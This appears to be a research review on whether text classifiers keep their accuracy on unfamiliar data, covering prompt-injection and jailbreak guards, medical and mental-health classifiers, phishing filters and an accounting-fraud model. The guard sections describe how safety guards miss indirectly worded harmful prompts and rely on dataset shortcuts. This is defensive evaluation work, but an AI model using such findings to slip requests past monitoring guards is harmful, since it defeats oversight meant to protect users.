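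| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the information that best identifies the dataset | −1.75 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The search for good settings was limited, and Fomin says a better version of the second remedy may exist.

Fomin's worst result came from trying to remove the information that identified the dataset by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best separated the datasets. Deleting 16 random directions instead lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks, at least with Llama. Deleting the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and lowered it by 34 on another.

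This overlap is not surprising, since an attack's subject and format are often part of what makes it an attack. A mention of a secret password helps identify a prompt as coming from the Mosscap dataset, but it is also a reasonable warning sign of an extraction attempt. Removing everything specific to a dataset will therefore remove some of these warning signs too.

Fomin also deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, and its AUC fell by only 0.1 points because other features carried much the same information. Fomin writes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap". LODO shows that a classifier with near-perfect scores on familiar sources can do much worse on unfamiliar ones, but the reasons are less certain.

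Other researchers have begun to use LODO for related questions. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the evaluation of the Gate AI detector uses LODO to check whether a threshold chosen on some datasets still works on another. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses it to test models that predict when a guard is wrong. When judging whether a guard's decisions on unseen datasets were correct, language models that had seen examples of its decisions were 10 to 26 points more accurate than a rule of always trusting the guard. The benefit was generally smaller for more accurate guards.

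Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing has limits even as a test of generalisation. If the datasets were all built with similar methods, the one left out differs little from the training data. If none of them resembles a company's traffic, the score could overstate or understate how well the classifier would perform on that traffic. LODO also doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands people who try to evade it.

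### New prompts for finished guards

Outsiders can't use LODO on a finished guard such as Qwen3Guard, because that would mean retraining it with each dataset left out in turn. They can write new prompts instead, as Young did in a preprint, testing ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts are worded indirectly, whereas the harmful purpose is explicit in many of the public ones.

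Young reports that every guard was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got 33.8% of the new ones right. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the larger drops may have occurred because the training data contained the public prompts, and argues that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

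However, about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. By Young's measure, it would have a generalisation gap of 32 points, even though it would behave identically on both sets.

The published figures allow a fairer comparison that uses only harmful prompts. Young gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts, all public prompts and all new prompts. The only missing figure is how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard passed. That number must be between zero and ten, so the right-hand columns of the table show each guard's recall as a range.

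| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts only | Harmful new prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
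| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |

When only harmful prompts are counted, Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point accuracy gap between the public and new prompts nearly disappears. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy was higher on the public set because that set included many harmless prompts, which it nearly always passed. Qwen3Guard's gap hardly changes, since it caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, a difference of at least 53 points. The drops for WildGuard and the larger Granite Guardian also remain substantial.

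The dataset description behind these calculations is inconsistent. The rows of Young's table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the table gives a total of 1,445, because the rows list 610 harmless prompts and the total includes only 510. Another table gives different sizes for two of the public collections. The ranges above assume 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts, because those numbers fit the published accuracies.

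Some of the labels are also open to dispute, but this is unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's result. Two or more annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the prompts marked harmful include ten deliberate borderline cases and some others that might at most break a company's rules. A guard with a different policy could reasonably let these pass. Even if 40 of the 135 harmful new prompts should have counted as harmless, and Qwen3Guard passed all 40, it would have caught only 41 to 52% of the other 95, at least 38 points below its recall on the public prompts.

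The more likely explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Young wrote them to test attack styles that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges that this could bias the results. A guard can miss indirectly worded requests even if it was never trained on the public prompts. Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination and lists other possible causes, including distribution shift and overfitting to a style of prompt.

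Researchers could tell these explanations apart by writing new prompts in the direct style of the public ones, much as Recht and colleagues built new test sets for old image benchmarks. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the new prompts, the indirect wording would explain most of the drop. If it caught far fewer, memorisation or overfitting to the public sets would be more plausible.

In another of Young's experiments, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven instruction templates. Young takes this as evidence that the model had learned general concepts of safety. The result fits poorly with severe overfitting, but it doesn't settle the question either, because nine in ten of the experiment's prompts were also public.

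A small gap is also a poor reason to choose a guard. A program that flagged half of all prompts at random would catch about half of the harmful ones in each set, so it would have no gap on them. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which Young says generalises best, also caught about half in both sets. It misjudged a third of the harmless prompts, and in 11% of cases it produced a conversational reply instead of a verdict. It probably caught more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard was right on 91% of the harmless ones.

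### Other comparisons of guards

A later comparison gives little support to Young's suggestion that Llama Guard 3 1B might be a better choice than Qwen3Guard for new attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) scored fifteen guards in a single run on public and some internal test sets. Qwen3Guard 8B beat Llama Guard 3 1B on all ten accuracy measures. The paper comes from the maker of a competing guard, which has an interest in how its own product ranks but no obvious reason to favour either of these rivals.

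Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is more independent of the guards' developers, although the company ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those compared. Every guard classified the same 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. XSTest is hand-written, and 250 of its 450 prompts are safe but contain words common in unsafe requests. The headline score averages the F1 on each set, so XSTest counts as much as ToxicChat, which has eleven times as many prompts. Artificial Analysis also reports missed harmful prompts and false alarms separately. These choices make the comparison fairer, but all three sets were public by 2024, so it can't show how the guards would do on unfamiliar data.

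False alarm rates depend on the choice of prompts just as much as missed attack rates do. *Exstill* (2026), also from a competing developer, tested guards on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 18% and 29% of them. In Young's study, where the harmless public prompts were mostly ordinary conversations, the larger Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged only 9% of all harmless prompts.

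OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives both internal and public results. The model checks each text against a written policy supplied as input, rather than against fixed categories. The table shows scores for the larger version, for the general model OpenAI built it from, and for Safety Reasoner, a classifier OpenAI uses internally.

| Model | Internal test, multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
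|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The difference between 82.9 and 46.3 isn't a measure of the deployment gap, because the internal test gives the model several policies at once and counts it as correct only if it gets every one right. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. If errors on them were independent, a model would score 46.3% by being right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, or 85.7% of the time on each of five.

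The same arithmetic applies to the difference between the models. gpt-oss-safeguard beats the general model by 14 points on the internal test and by less than three on each public set. With ten policies, 14 points on the internal test would correspond to only about three points on each policy, so the public sets do not necessarily hide a large improvement. The report cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a company with that much data may do better by training its own.

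Recall on a test set also doesn't show how much protection a guard adds, because the AI system behind it already refuses many harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that guards generally caught a larger share of the requests the system would have refused anyway than of those it would have answered.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes test sets that the security company Sangfor built from its customers' traffic. Six cover new types of attack and include harmful prompts that Sangfor's guard had missed and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged. Sangfor trained three other language models as guards and updated each several times to deal with these types. Their scores on the new types rose from low to high, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The starting scores were low partly because Sangfor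 chose cases that a similar guard had got wrong. Still, a buyer who looked only at the general benchmarks would have seen almost no difference between the first version and the last.

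## Do medical text classifiers keep their accuracy with new patients and hospitals?

Some do, mostly those that identify something a doctor has already written down, such as the reason for a prescription. Classifiers tend to lose more accuracy when they must infer something the text doesn't state. Some classifiers meant to detect mental illness from social media posts do no better than guessing on diagnosed patients.

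Although readers can usually tell from a post alone whether it is hateful, a post may not show whether its writer has schizophrenia. Developers of mental-health classifiers therefore have to get their labels from something other than the post. If those labels are poor, a test set labeled the same way won't reveal the errors.

### Public posts in place of a diagnosis

Few diagnosed patients share their social media posts with researchers, so many studies rely on a proxy label, a public behaviour that stands in for the diagnosis. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained three classifiers, each on a different proxy for schizophrenia, and a fourth on the posts of diagnosed patients. They tested all four on the same 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers, whose status they knew from clinical assessments.

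| Whom the training data counted as having schizophrenia | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 861 followers of a schizophrenia charity on Twitter | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| 412 people who tweeted that they had the diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| 153 people whose tweeted diagnosis psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
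| 68 diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier trained on the charity's followers did best in cross-validation and worst on patients. It treated words such as "illness", "stigma" and "help" as signs of schizophrenia, and swearing as a sign of health. These cues are reasonable for recognising a charity's followers, who include carers, professionals and campaigners. But the classifier labelled a patient who swore a lot as healthy, and a healthy person who had casually mentioned mental health as having schizophrenia.

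The main fault was the proxy label, which was a poor indicator of who was ill. Cross-validation couldn't reveal this because the training and validation data used the same label. Tuning to the test set doesn't explain the result, since Ernala and colleagues chose each classifier by cross-validation before testing it on the 29 people.

But the test included only 20 patients and nine healthy people, so the 95% margin of error on an AUC near 0.5 is about ±0.23 by a standard formula. The second and third classifiers may have been somewhat better than guessing, while the first was clearly worse. Labeling everyone a patient would have been 69% accurate, which is higher than all three proxy classifiers and not far below the 76% accuracy of the classifier trained on patients.

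A change of platform may also have contributed. The proxy data came from Twitter, whereas 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues argue that the language was equivalent on both platforms, citing a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers. But 0.84 is lower than the 0.907 they found, by a similar measure, between the patients and the charity's followers, whom they treat as the most distant of the three proxies. The platform could also have helped the fourth classifier a little, because 83% of the patients supplied Facebook data but only 58% of the healthy volunteers did. A rule that labelled every Facebook user a patient would have had an AUC of about 0.62.

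Depression classifiers have a similar problem. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) used five datasets and found that classifiers performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate performance. The results show that part of what a classifier learns is specific to one dataset or platform, which suggests both shortcuts and distribution shift. The labels are also doubtful because they were proxies in both training and testing, so the experiments can't show how well any classifier recognises clinical depression.

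Classifiers can also lose accuracy between datasets from the same platform. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes three Reddit collections that cover different forums and periods and identify depressed users in different ways. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) reports results for models trained on one such collection and tested on another. Ordinary BERT could use any cue, while the alternatives had to base their decisions on symptoms from the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The alternatives did better than BERT in many of the transfers. Since the platform was the same throughout, BERT had probably learned quirks of how researchers had assembled each collection.

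*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) reports that some studies still use proxy labels, inferring a diagnosis from membership of a depression forum or from a statement such as "I have depression". *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers apply that one label to a person's posts however long a period they cover, which can mislead a classifier even when the statement is true.

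### Depression interviews and the interviewer's questions

Interviews allow better labels, because every participant can complete a questionnaire. DAIC-WOZ, a widely used public dataset, contains 189 interviews and each participant's score on a standard depression questionnaire. An animated character called Ellie asked the questions, and a person in another room controlled her and chose her prompts from a set of 191.

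Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network that links each interview to the words in it. They trained each model once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. They tested both models on 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The last column below follows from the F1 scores they published for each class.

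| Model | Words used | Macro F1 | Interviews misclassified (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | participant's | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | participant's | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 4 |
| Two graph networks, which must both flag the participant | both | 0.90 | 3 |

Classifiers could use Ellie's words to detect depression because she didn't ask everyone the same questions. When participants said they had been diagnosed with depression, she asked follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy and why they had stopped. In one interview, the graph network based its decision on four of her questions. Most of the questions that helped detect depression came late in the interviews. Longformer had an F1 score of 0.84 with either all of Ellie's words or only the second half, but 0.60 with only the first half.

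This is a shortcut, although a past diagnosis is real evidence of depression. A screening program is most useful for people who have not yet been diagnosed, and their answers would not prompt the same follow-up questions. The classifier may also be relying on the judgment of the person controlling Ellie, who decided when to ask more.

Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the shortcut to score 0.90, at the time the highest score reported on this dataset from text alone. Earlier models had scored between 0.77 and 0.86 when they used both speakers' words, and between 0.60 and 0.84 when they used only the participant's. Some of that advantage may come from the follow-up questions. But the gap between each of the best models and the next amounts to a single interview, so their ranking means little.

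A second problem with these scores is that researchers compared their models on the same 35 interviews, because the organisers of a competition had withheld the labels for the 47 interviews in the official test set. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) have since used that set in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. They chose the version of each model that did best on the 35 interviews, then scored it on the 47.

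| Model | Words used | Macro F1 on the 35 | Macro F1 on the 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | participant's | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Ellie's | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Longformer | participant's | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Tuning probably explains part of the graph network's 26-point drop. If ten versions each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would typically score about 82% on 35 interviews. The network's design may also have suited these interviews from the start, since an earlier paper had reported 0.84 for it on the same 35. Chance could explain some of the drop too, because accuracy can easily differ by nearly 20 points between samples this small. The participants in the two sets may have differed as well, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

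The new results also make the size of the shortcut less certain. On the 47 interviews, the graph network scored three points higher with Ellie's words than with the participants' words, but Longformer scored 15 points lower.

Watawana and colleagues found a much larger effect in ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 others. Longformer had an F1 of 0.98 using the interviewers' words and 0.79 using the participants', even though the interviewers had been told to ask as little as possible. Transcription errors may be part of the explanation. The researchers produced the interviewer's text by automatically transcribing everything between the participant's turns. In an English dataset prepared the same way, one published example of an interviewer's line is "Thanks for watching!", which looks like a mistake. Such errors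 could give the model information about pauses or recording conditions, which would be another shortcut.

### Notes by other doctors and other hospitals

DAIC-WOZ is open to researchers everywhere, but most studies of hospital notes use private records, so they can't measure overfitting to a public test set. When a classifier scores lower at a second hospital, the drop reflects distribution shift and any overfitting to the developers' own test data.

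Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found one of the larger drops in accuracy in Chongqing, China. In *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, they trained a model on 10,827 records from one hospital, dated up to 2022, to give each injury one of 337 codes for its type and severity. The model's accuracy was 89.7% on later records from the same hospital but 71.3% on 244 records from an emergency centre in the same city.

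Tang and colleagues call this a slight decrease and attribute it to differences in data between institutions. The patients did differ, since traffic crashes caused 16.6% of the injuries in the first test and 43.9% in the second. But the larger share of crashes can't account for the whole drop. In the most extreme case, all of the model's errors at the first hospital would have been on traffic injuries. With an overall accuracy of 89.7%, it would then have been right about roughly 38% of those injuries. At the same rates, its accuracy on the second hospital's patients would have been about 73%, still above the actual figure.

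Differences in how the hospitals word diagnoses probably also contributed, because the model relied heavily on that wording. Without the diagnosis field, its accuracy at the first hospital was only 60%. The labels may also differ between hospitals, since doctors use some judgment in choosing a severity code and coding practice varies.

A change of doctor can affect a classifier's accuracy more than a change of hospital. In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) studied a program that reads notes about patients with epilepsy and decides whether each patient is free of seizures, is still having them, or can't be classified from the note. They had trained it on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. They measured agreement, the share of notes on which the program gave the same answer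 as human readers. All the changes below are relative to agreement on notes by the Pennsylvania specialists.

| Authors of the new notes | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| General neurologists at Pennsylvania | −17 points |
| Other kinds of doctor and care provider at Pennsylvania | −29 points |
| Epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan | −12 points |

Each new group had only 100 notes, so the difference between 12 and 17 points could be chance, but the difference between 12 and 29 is less likely to be. The neurologists' notes were no harder for people to interpret, since two human readers agreed on them as often as on the specialists' notes. The readers agreed somewhat less often on the other providers' notes.

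Xie and colleagues also found that the program did better on notes that resembled its training notes. For this task, the text around the key sentence mattered more than the key sentence itself. A heart doctor's note might mention seizures once and then move on to other problems, whereas an epilepsy specialist's note is mostly about epilepsy.

The same program also copied out the passage stating how often a patient had seizures. Among notes that contained such a passage, it did worse on those by non-specialists than on those by specialists. Yet its overall F1 on this task was 12 points higher on the other Pennsylvania providers' notes than on the specialists'. The score was higher because the program earned full marks for correctly finding nothing, and only 7% of the other providers' notes contained such a passage, compared with 36% of the specialists'.

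### Tasks that transferred well

Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler task in *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*. When doctors in Oxfordshire prescribe an antibiotic, they type a short reason, such as "UTI" for a urinary tract infection. Yuan and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT to sort these reasons into 11 categories, using the 4,000 most common entries at three Oxford hospitals. Its average F1 was 0.97 on other prescriptions from those hospitals and 0.98 at a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles away.

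The Banbury entries seem to have been easier. GPT-4, which had no training on any of the hospitals' data, scored 0.71 in Oxford and 0.86 in Banbury, and a set of keyword rules scored 0.71 and 0.74. BERT's score rose by one point, but it might have fallen slightly if the Banbury entries had been as hard as Oxford's. Even so, an F1 of 0.98 means few errors. Prescribers also repeat themselves so often that the 4,000 training entries cover 84% of Oxford's prescriptions. This repetition would be leakage in a test of how well a model handles new wording, but it is fair here because doctors will keep typing common entries such as "UTI".

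Results were similar for radiology reports. Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries*, trained a model at Yale to mark terms for injuries, sizes and locations in reports on head scans. Its BERT-based version had an F1 of 98.4% at Yale, 99.0% at a Boston hospital and 98.2% at one in Wisconsin. A second program used the marked terms to decide which injuries the patient had, and its F1 fell from about 96% to 93% on outside reports.

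A model for identifying heart failure also transferred well between hospitals, though better in one direction than the other. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, used 1,400 notes from each of two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel. Readers had marked each note for whether its author affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure. The best model was a simple one that counted keywords, diagnosis codes and prescribed drugs. Trained at Beth Israel and tested at Massachusetts General, it had an AUC of 0.968, the same as in cross-validation on both hospitals together. In the other direction, the AUC was 0.927.

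Sumsion and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may classify heart failure differently or record different information. Their published counts show that the heart-failure code was much less informative at Beth Israel than at Massachusetts General. At Massachusetts General, 48% of the notes from patients with the code affirmed the diagnosis, compared with 13% of the notes from patients without it. At Beth Israel the figures were 39% and 30%. A model trained at Massachusetts General could therefore learn to rely on the code and then make errors at Beth Israel. A model trained at Beth Israel would have to rely mainly on the wording of the notes, which works at both hospitals.

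### Why some classifiers transferred and others didn't

The table compares the tasks by number of possible answers and amount of training data. The scores in the last column are based on different measures, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Task | Possible answers | Labelled training texts | Change at another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign an injury code | 337 | 10,827 | −18 points |
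| Decide whether the patient is free of seizures | 3 | 700 | −12 points |
| Decide whether the note affirms heart failure | 2 | 1,400 | −4 or 0 points |
| Decide which injuries a scan report describes | 13 types of finding | 75 | −3 points |
| Sort reasons for antibiotics | 11 | 4,000 | +1 point |
| Mark terms in scan reports | 64 kinds of term | 2,521 | within 1 point |

The model with the most training data had the largest drop in accuracy, so more data didn't prevent losses. The amount of data per label may matter more. The injury model had about 32 records per code, while the antibiotic model had hundreds of entries per category.

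Narrow tasks did transfer better, if "narrow" means that the answer is already in the text. Two of the studies let us compare tasks at the same hospitals under mostly the same conditions. The epilepsy program scored only one point lower in Michigan than in Pennsylvania at copying out seizure frequencies, and one point lower at copying out the dates of last seizures, but 12 points lower at deciding whether the patient was seizure-free. At the hospitals outside Yale, accuracy held up slightly better for marking terms than for deciding which injuries the patient had. The Michigan evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because one of the researchers graded the passages the program had copied instead of labelling the notes independently, which may have made him more lenient.

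Shared documentation habits probably also helped. In ways relevant to the program, the epilepsy specialists at two universities wrote more alike than different kinds of doctors within one university did. The antibiotic prescribers all worked in one county.

The hospital studies had better labels than the social media studies, where the labels often described the wrong people. Label quality explains the differences among the hospital studies much less well. Two researchers independently labelled the antibiotic entries and a third settled their disagreements, whereas only one person read each heart-failure note, yet the heart-failure model still transferred.

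### External validation in practice

External validation means testing a classifier on data from an institution that supplied no training data. This is difficult because privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing notes. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by running their program inside the University of Michigan, so no records left either institution. They first had to change how the program located the relevant part of each note, because Michigan's notes had different headings. Even then, 15% of the passages it selected lacked some of the information needed. A hospital that installed the program without this adjustment would probably have had worse results.

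External validation data can also be less independent of the training data than the name suggests. Banbury supplied no training data, but its records come from the same regional database as Oxford's. Success at Banbury is good evidence that a classifier will work at hospitals with similar prescribing forms, but weaker evidence that it will work at a hospital in another country.

Researchers also usually test on selected records. In the epilepsy study, all the notes by non-specialists contained the word "seizure". Tang and colleagues began with 26,810 patients and kept 13,216 records. They excluded records that a hospital would still have to code, including those with missing information or very rare codes.

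Sumsion and colleagues' sample had a much higher proportion of heart failure patients than a hospital normally would, so they tried to correct for this selection. They divided patients into four groups according to whether they had a relevant code or drug, and estimated an overall error rate of 1.6% for ordinary patients. This can't be right, because the error rates in the four groups ranged from 7.4% to 9.4%, and an average must lie within that range. They multiplied each group's error rate by the share of that group with heart failure, when they should have used the group's share of all patients. With the correct weights, the estimate is about 8.5%.

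The true error rate could be lower than 8.5%, because the researchers chose notes that contained heart-related keywords, and ordinary notes may be easier to classify. But only 2.2% of their 1,000 randomly chosen patients had heart failure, so at that rate the model would make more mistakes than a program that never flagged anyone.

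## What is known about fraud and scam screening in finance?

Banks publish very little about how well their text filters catch fraud, so most of the evidence comes from public data. Scores on those data are often too high. In the usual phishing datasets, a classifier can do well by recognising which collection an email came from. In a prominent study of accounting fraud, much of the model's success came from detecting frauds after training on earlier years of the same frauds.

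Organisations and security companies often supply email data only under non-disclosure agreements, which prevent researchers from releasing it, as *Phishing Codebook* (2024) explains. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, found that more and more researchers were using private datasets or companies' email logs. Outsiders can't rerun these studies because they don't have access to the data.

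### Phishing datasets built from two sources

A phishing email is made to look as if it comes from a trustworthy sender, often a bank, to obtain passwords or money. To train a filter, researchers also need legitimate emails, and few people want theirs published. Many researchers therefore use the archive of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The archive holds about 500,000 emails from 150 employees, mostly senior executives, according to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026). The most popular source of phishing emails is a collection that Jose Nazario built from his own inbox and screened by hand.

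*Catching the Phish* (2019) combined 10,000 Enron emails with 9,962 phishing emails from Nazario. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) used 2,500 from each source and limited the phishing emails to those from 2015 to 2024 to capture newer tactics. This makes the phishing more realistic, but it also makes every legitimate email more than a decade older than every phishing email.

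The UCI SMS Spam Collection, a standard set of text messages, has a similar weakness. Most of its legitimate messages come from a collection made in Singapore, while more than half of its spam comes from a British website where people reported unwanted texts.

A classifier can succeed on such data by recognising the source, as it can on Fomin's single-class prompt datasets. It could flag every email that mentions a recent product and pass every email about Enron's business, but at a bank today that rule would flag a large share of honest mail. *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (2026) found direct signs of this shortcut. Its classifier's strongest indicators of legitimate mail included "enron", "houston" (the company's home city) and "vince". Deleting those words would not remove the shortcut, because the Enron emails also differ in other ways. According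 to *SOK*, many have incomplete headers, and some addresses and domains are disguised.

Splitting the emails by date doesn't expose the shortcut either. *Catching the Phish* sorted the legitimate and phishing emails separately by date before splitting them, to imitate training on present data and predicting future data. But the later legitimate emails still came from Enron, so the same cues would work on them.

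New test datasets can still pair recent unwanted email with older legitimate email. Berjawi et al. (2026), in *AURA*, held back two datasets to measure how well their detector generalises. One pairs 3,000 phishing emails from 2015 to 2025 with 3,000 Enron emails, and the other pairs 39,439 spam emails from the same years with 39,439 Enron emails. A detector that simply flagged every recent email would pass both tests, so they can't show whether this detector relies on recency.

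One remedy is to draw each class from several sources, which should make any single source's quirks less useful to a classifier. *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes and Maia, 2025) merged 135,894 emails from several public collections, and its best classifier reached an F1 of 98.34%. That score comes from tests within the merged collection, not on mail from elsewhere.

Labels may not mean the same thing in different collections, which makes tests across them hard to interpret. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) used 39,154 emails from the CEAS_08 collection for its cross-dataset test. About 56% are labelled "suspicious", but most of these are spam, included on the reasoning that spam and phishing both use persuasion, urgency and deceit. If a phishing filter let through an advertisement for cheap watches, this test would count it as an error, though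 a bank might find it acceptable. As with hate speech, a drop in performance between datasets could reflect a different definition.

Leakage is also likely, because scammers send the same template to many people. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) therefore warns against splitting emails at random. Its developers rejected two other collections that turned out to be synthetic or to contain only a few dozen distinct texts. Their main test of generalisation used 369 held-back real phishing emails, about 15% of those they had. If a filter caught 95% of these, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. The other 85% went into training, so the test emails come from sources the filter has already seen.

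### A fraud that crossed from training into testing

Research on accounting fraud shows more clearly how much a flawed test can inflate a result, because outsiders were able to rerun the work. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded US Firms*, trained a model on 28 figures from companies' annual accounts, such as total assets and inventories. The model used no text, but the error in its evaluation could just as easily occur with text.

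A company counted as fraudulent in a given year if the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later issued an enforcement release about that year's accounts. The dataset covers 146,045 annual reports from 1991 to 2014, of which 964 (0.7%) are fraudulent. To test the model on 2003, Bao and colleagues trained it on reports up to 2001, then flagged the 1% of 2003 reports with the highest scores. They repeated this for each year to 2008. In total the model found 16 fraudulent reports, while an older and simpler model, a logistic regression on seven variables, found nine.

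The split by year can put the same fraud in both the training and test data, because a fraud often lasts several years. Delphi Corporation's ran from 2000 to 2004. If Delphi's early reports are in the training data with the label "fraud", a flexible model can learn to recognise Delphi by its size and other stable figures and then flag it again in 2003. That is weak evidence that the model could spot a fraud at another company. The label also relies on information that nobody had in 2003, because the SEC did not issue its release on Delphi until 2006.

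Bao and colleagues knew about this problem and report that they changed a fraud's training labels to "not fraud" whenever it spanned both periods. Their program found these frauds by matching case identifiers across the two sets. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 cases had two identifiers. When a report was missing from the middle of a fraud, usually because one accounting figure was unavailable, the later years got a new identifier. The program therefore treated Delphi's early and late reports as separate frauds and left the early ones labelled as fraud.

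Those 17 cases accounted for 10 of the 16 hits. Walker restored the original identifiers, ran the same program, and got nine hits. Precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, against 2.63% for the older model. (Running the program without any change gave 15 hits, for reasons Walker could not determine.)

Both models found nine fraudulent reports, so Walker's conclusion that the older model is better goes slightly too far. The corrected model also did better than chance. It flagged about 360 reports, and picking that many at random would have found only two or three frauds, if fraud was as common in those years as in the whole dataset.

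In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021), Bao and colleagues reported finding no evidence that the issue changed their conclusions. They also readjusted the model after changing the labels, which produced one more hit than Walker got. In *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021), Walker objected that they had not explained how they chose the new setting. If they chose it based on its test results, the extra hit would be an example of adaptive overfitting.

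The journal published a correction in 2022. According to Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, it attributes the problem to a coding error that left about 10% of the spanning cases unchanged, and includes an acknowledgement that this had helped the model. The table uses figures from Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, with some of the older model's scores calculated from the percentage differences.

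| Results for 2003–2008 | New model, 2020 | Older model, 2020 | New model, corrected | Older model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent reports in the top 1% | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Ranking score for the top 1% (NDCG) | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.723 | 0.671 |

The ranking score counts the fraudulent reports in the top 1%, giving more weight to those ranked higher. It fell by half. AUC hardly moved because it changes little when a few reports drop out of the top 1% but still rank fairly high. The new model still leads by five points on AUC. However, Bao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the ranking score was more useful to regulators, who can investigate only a few companies.

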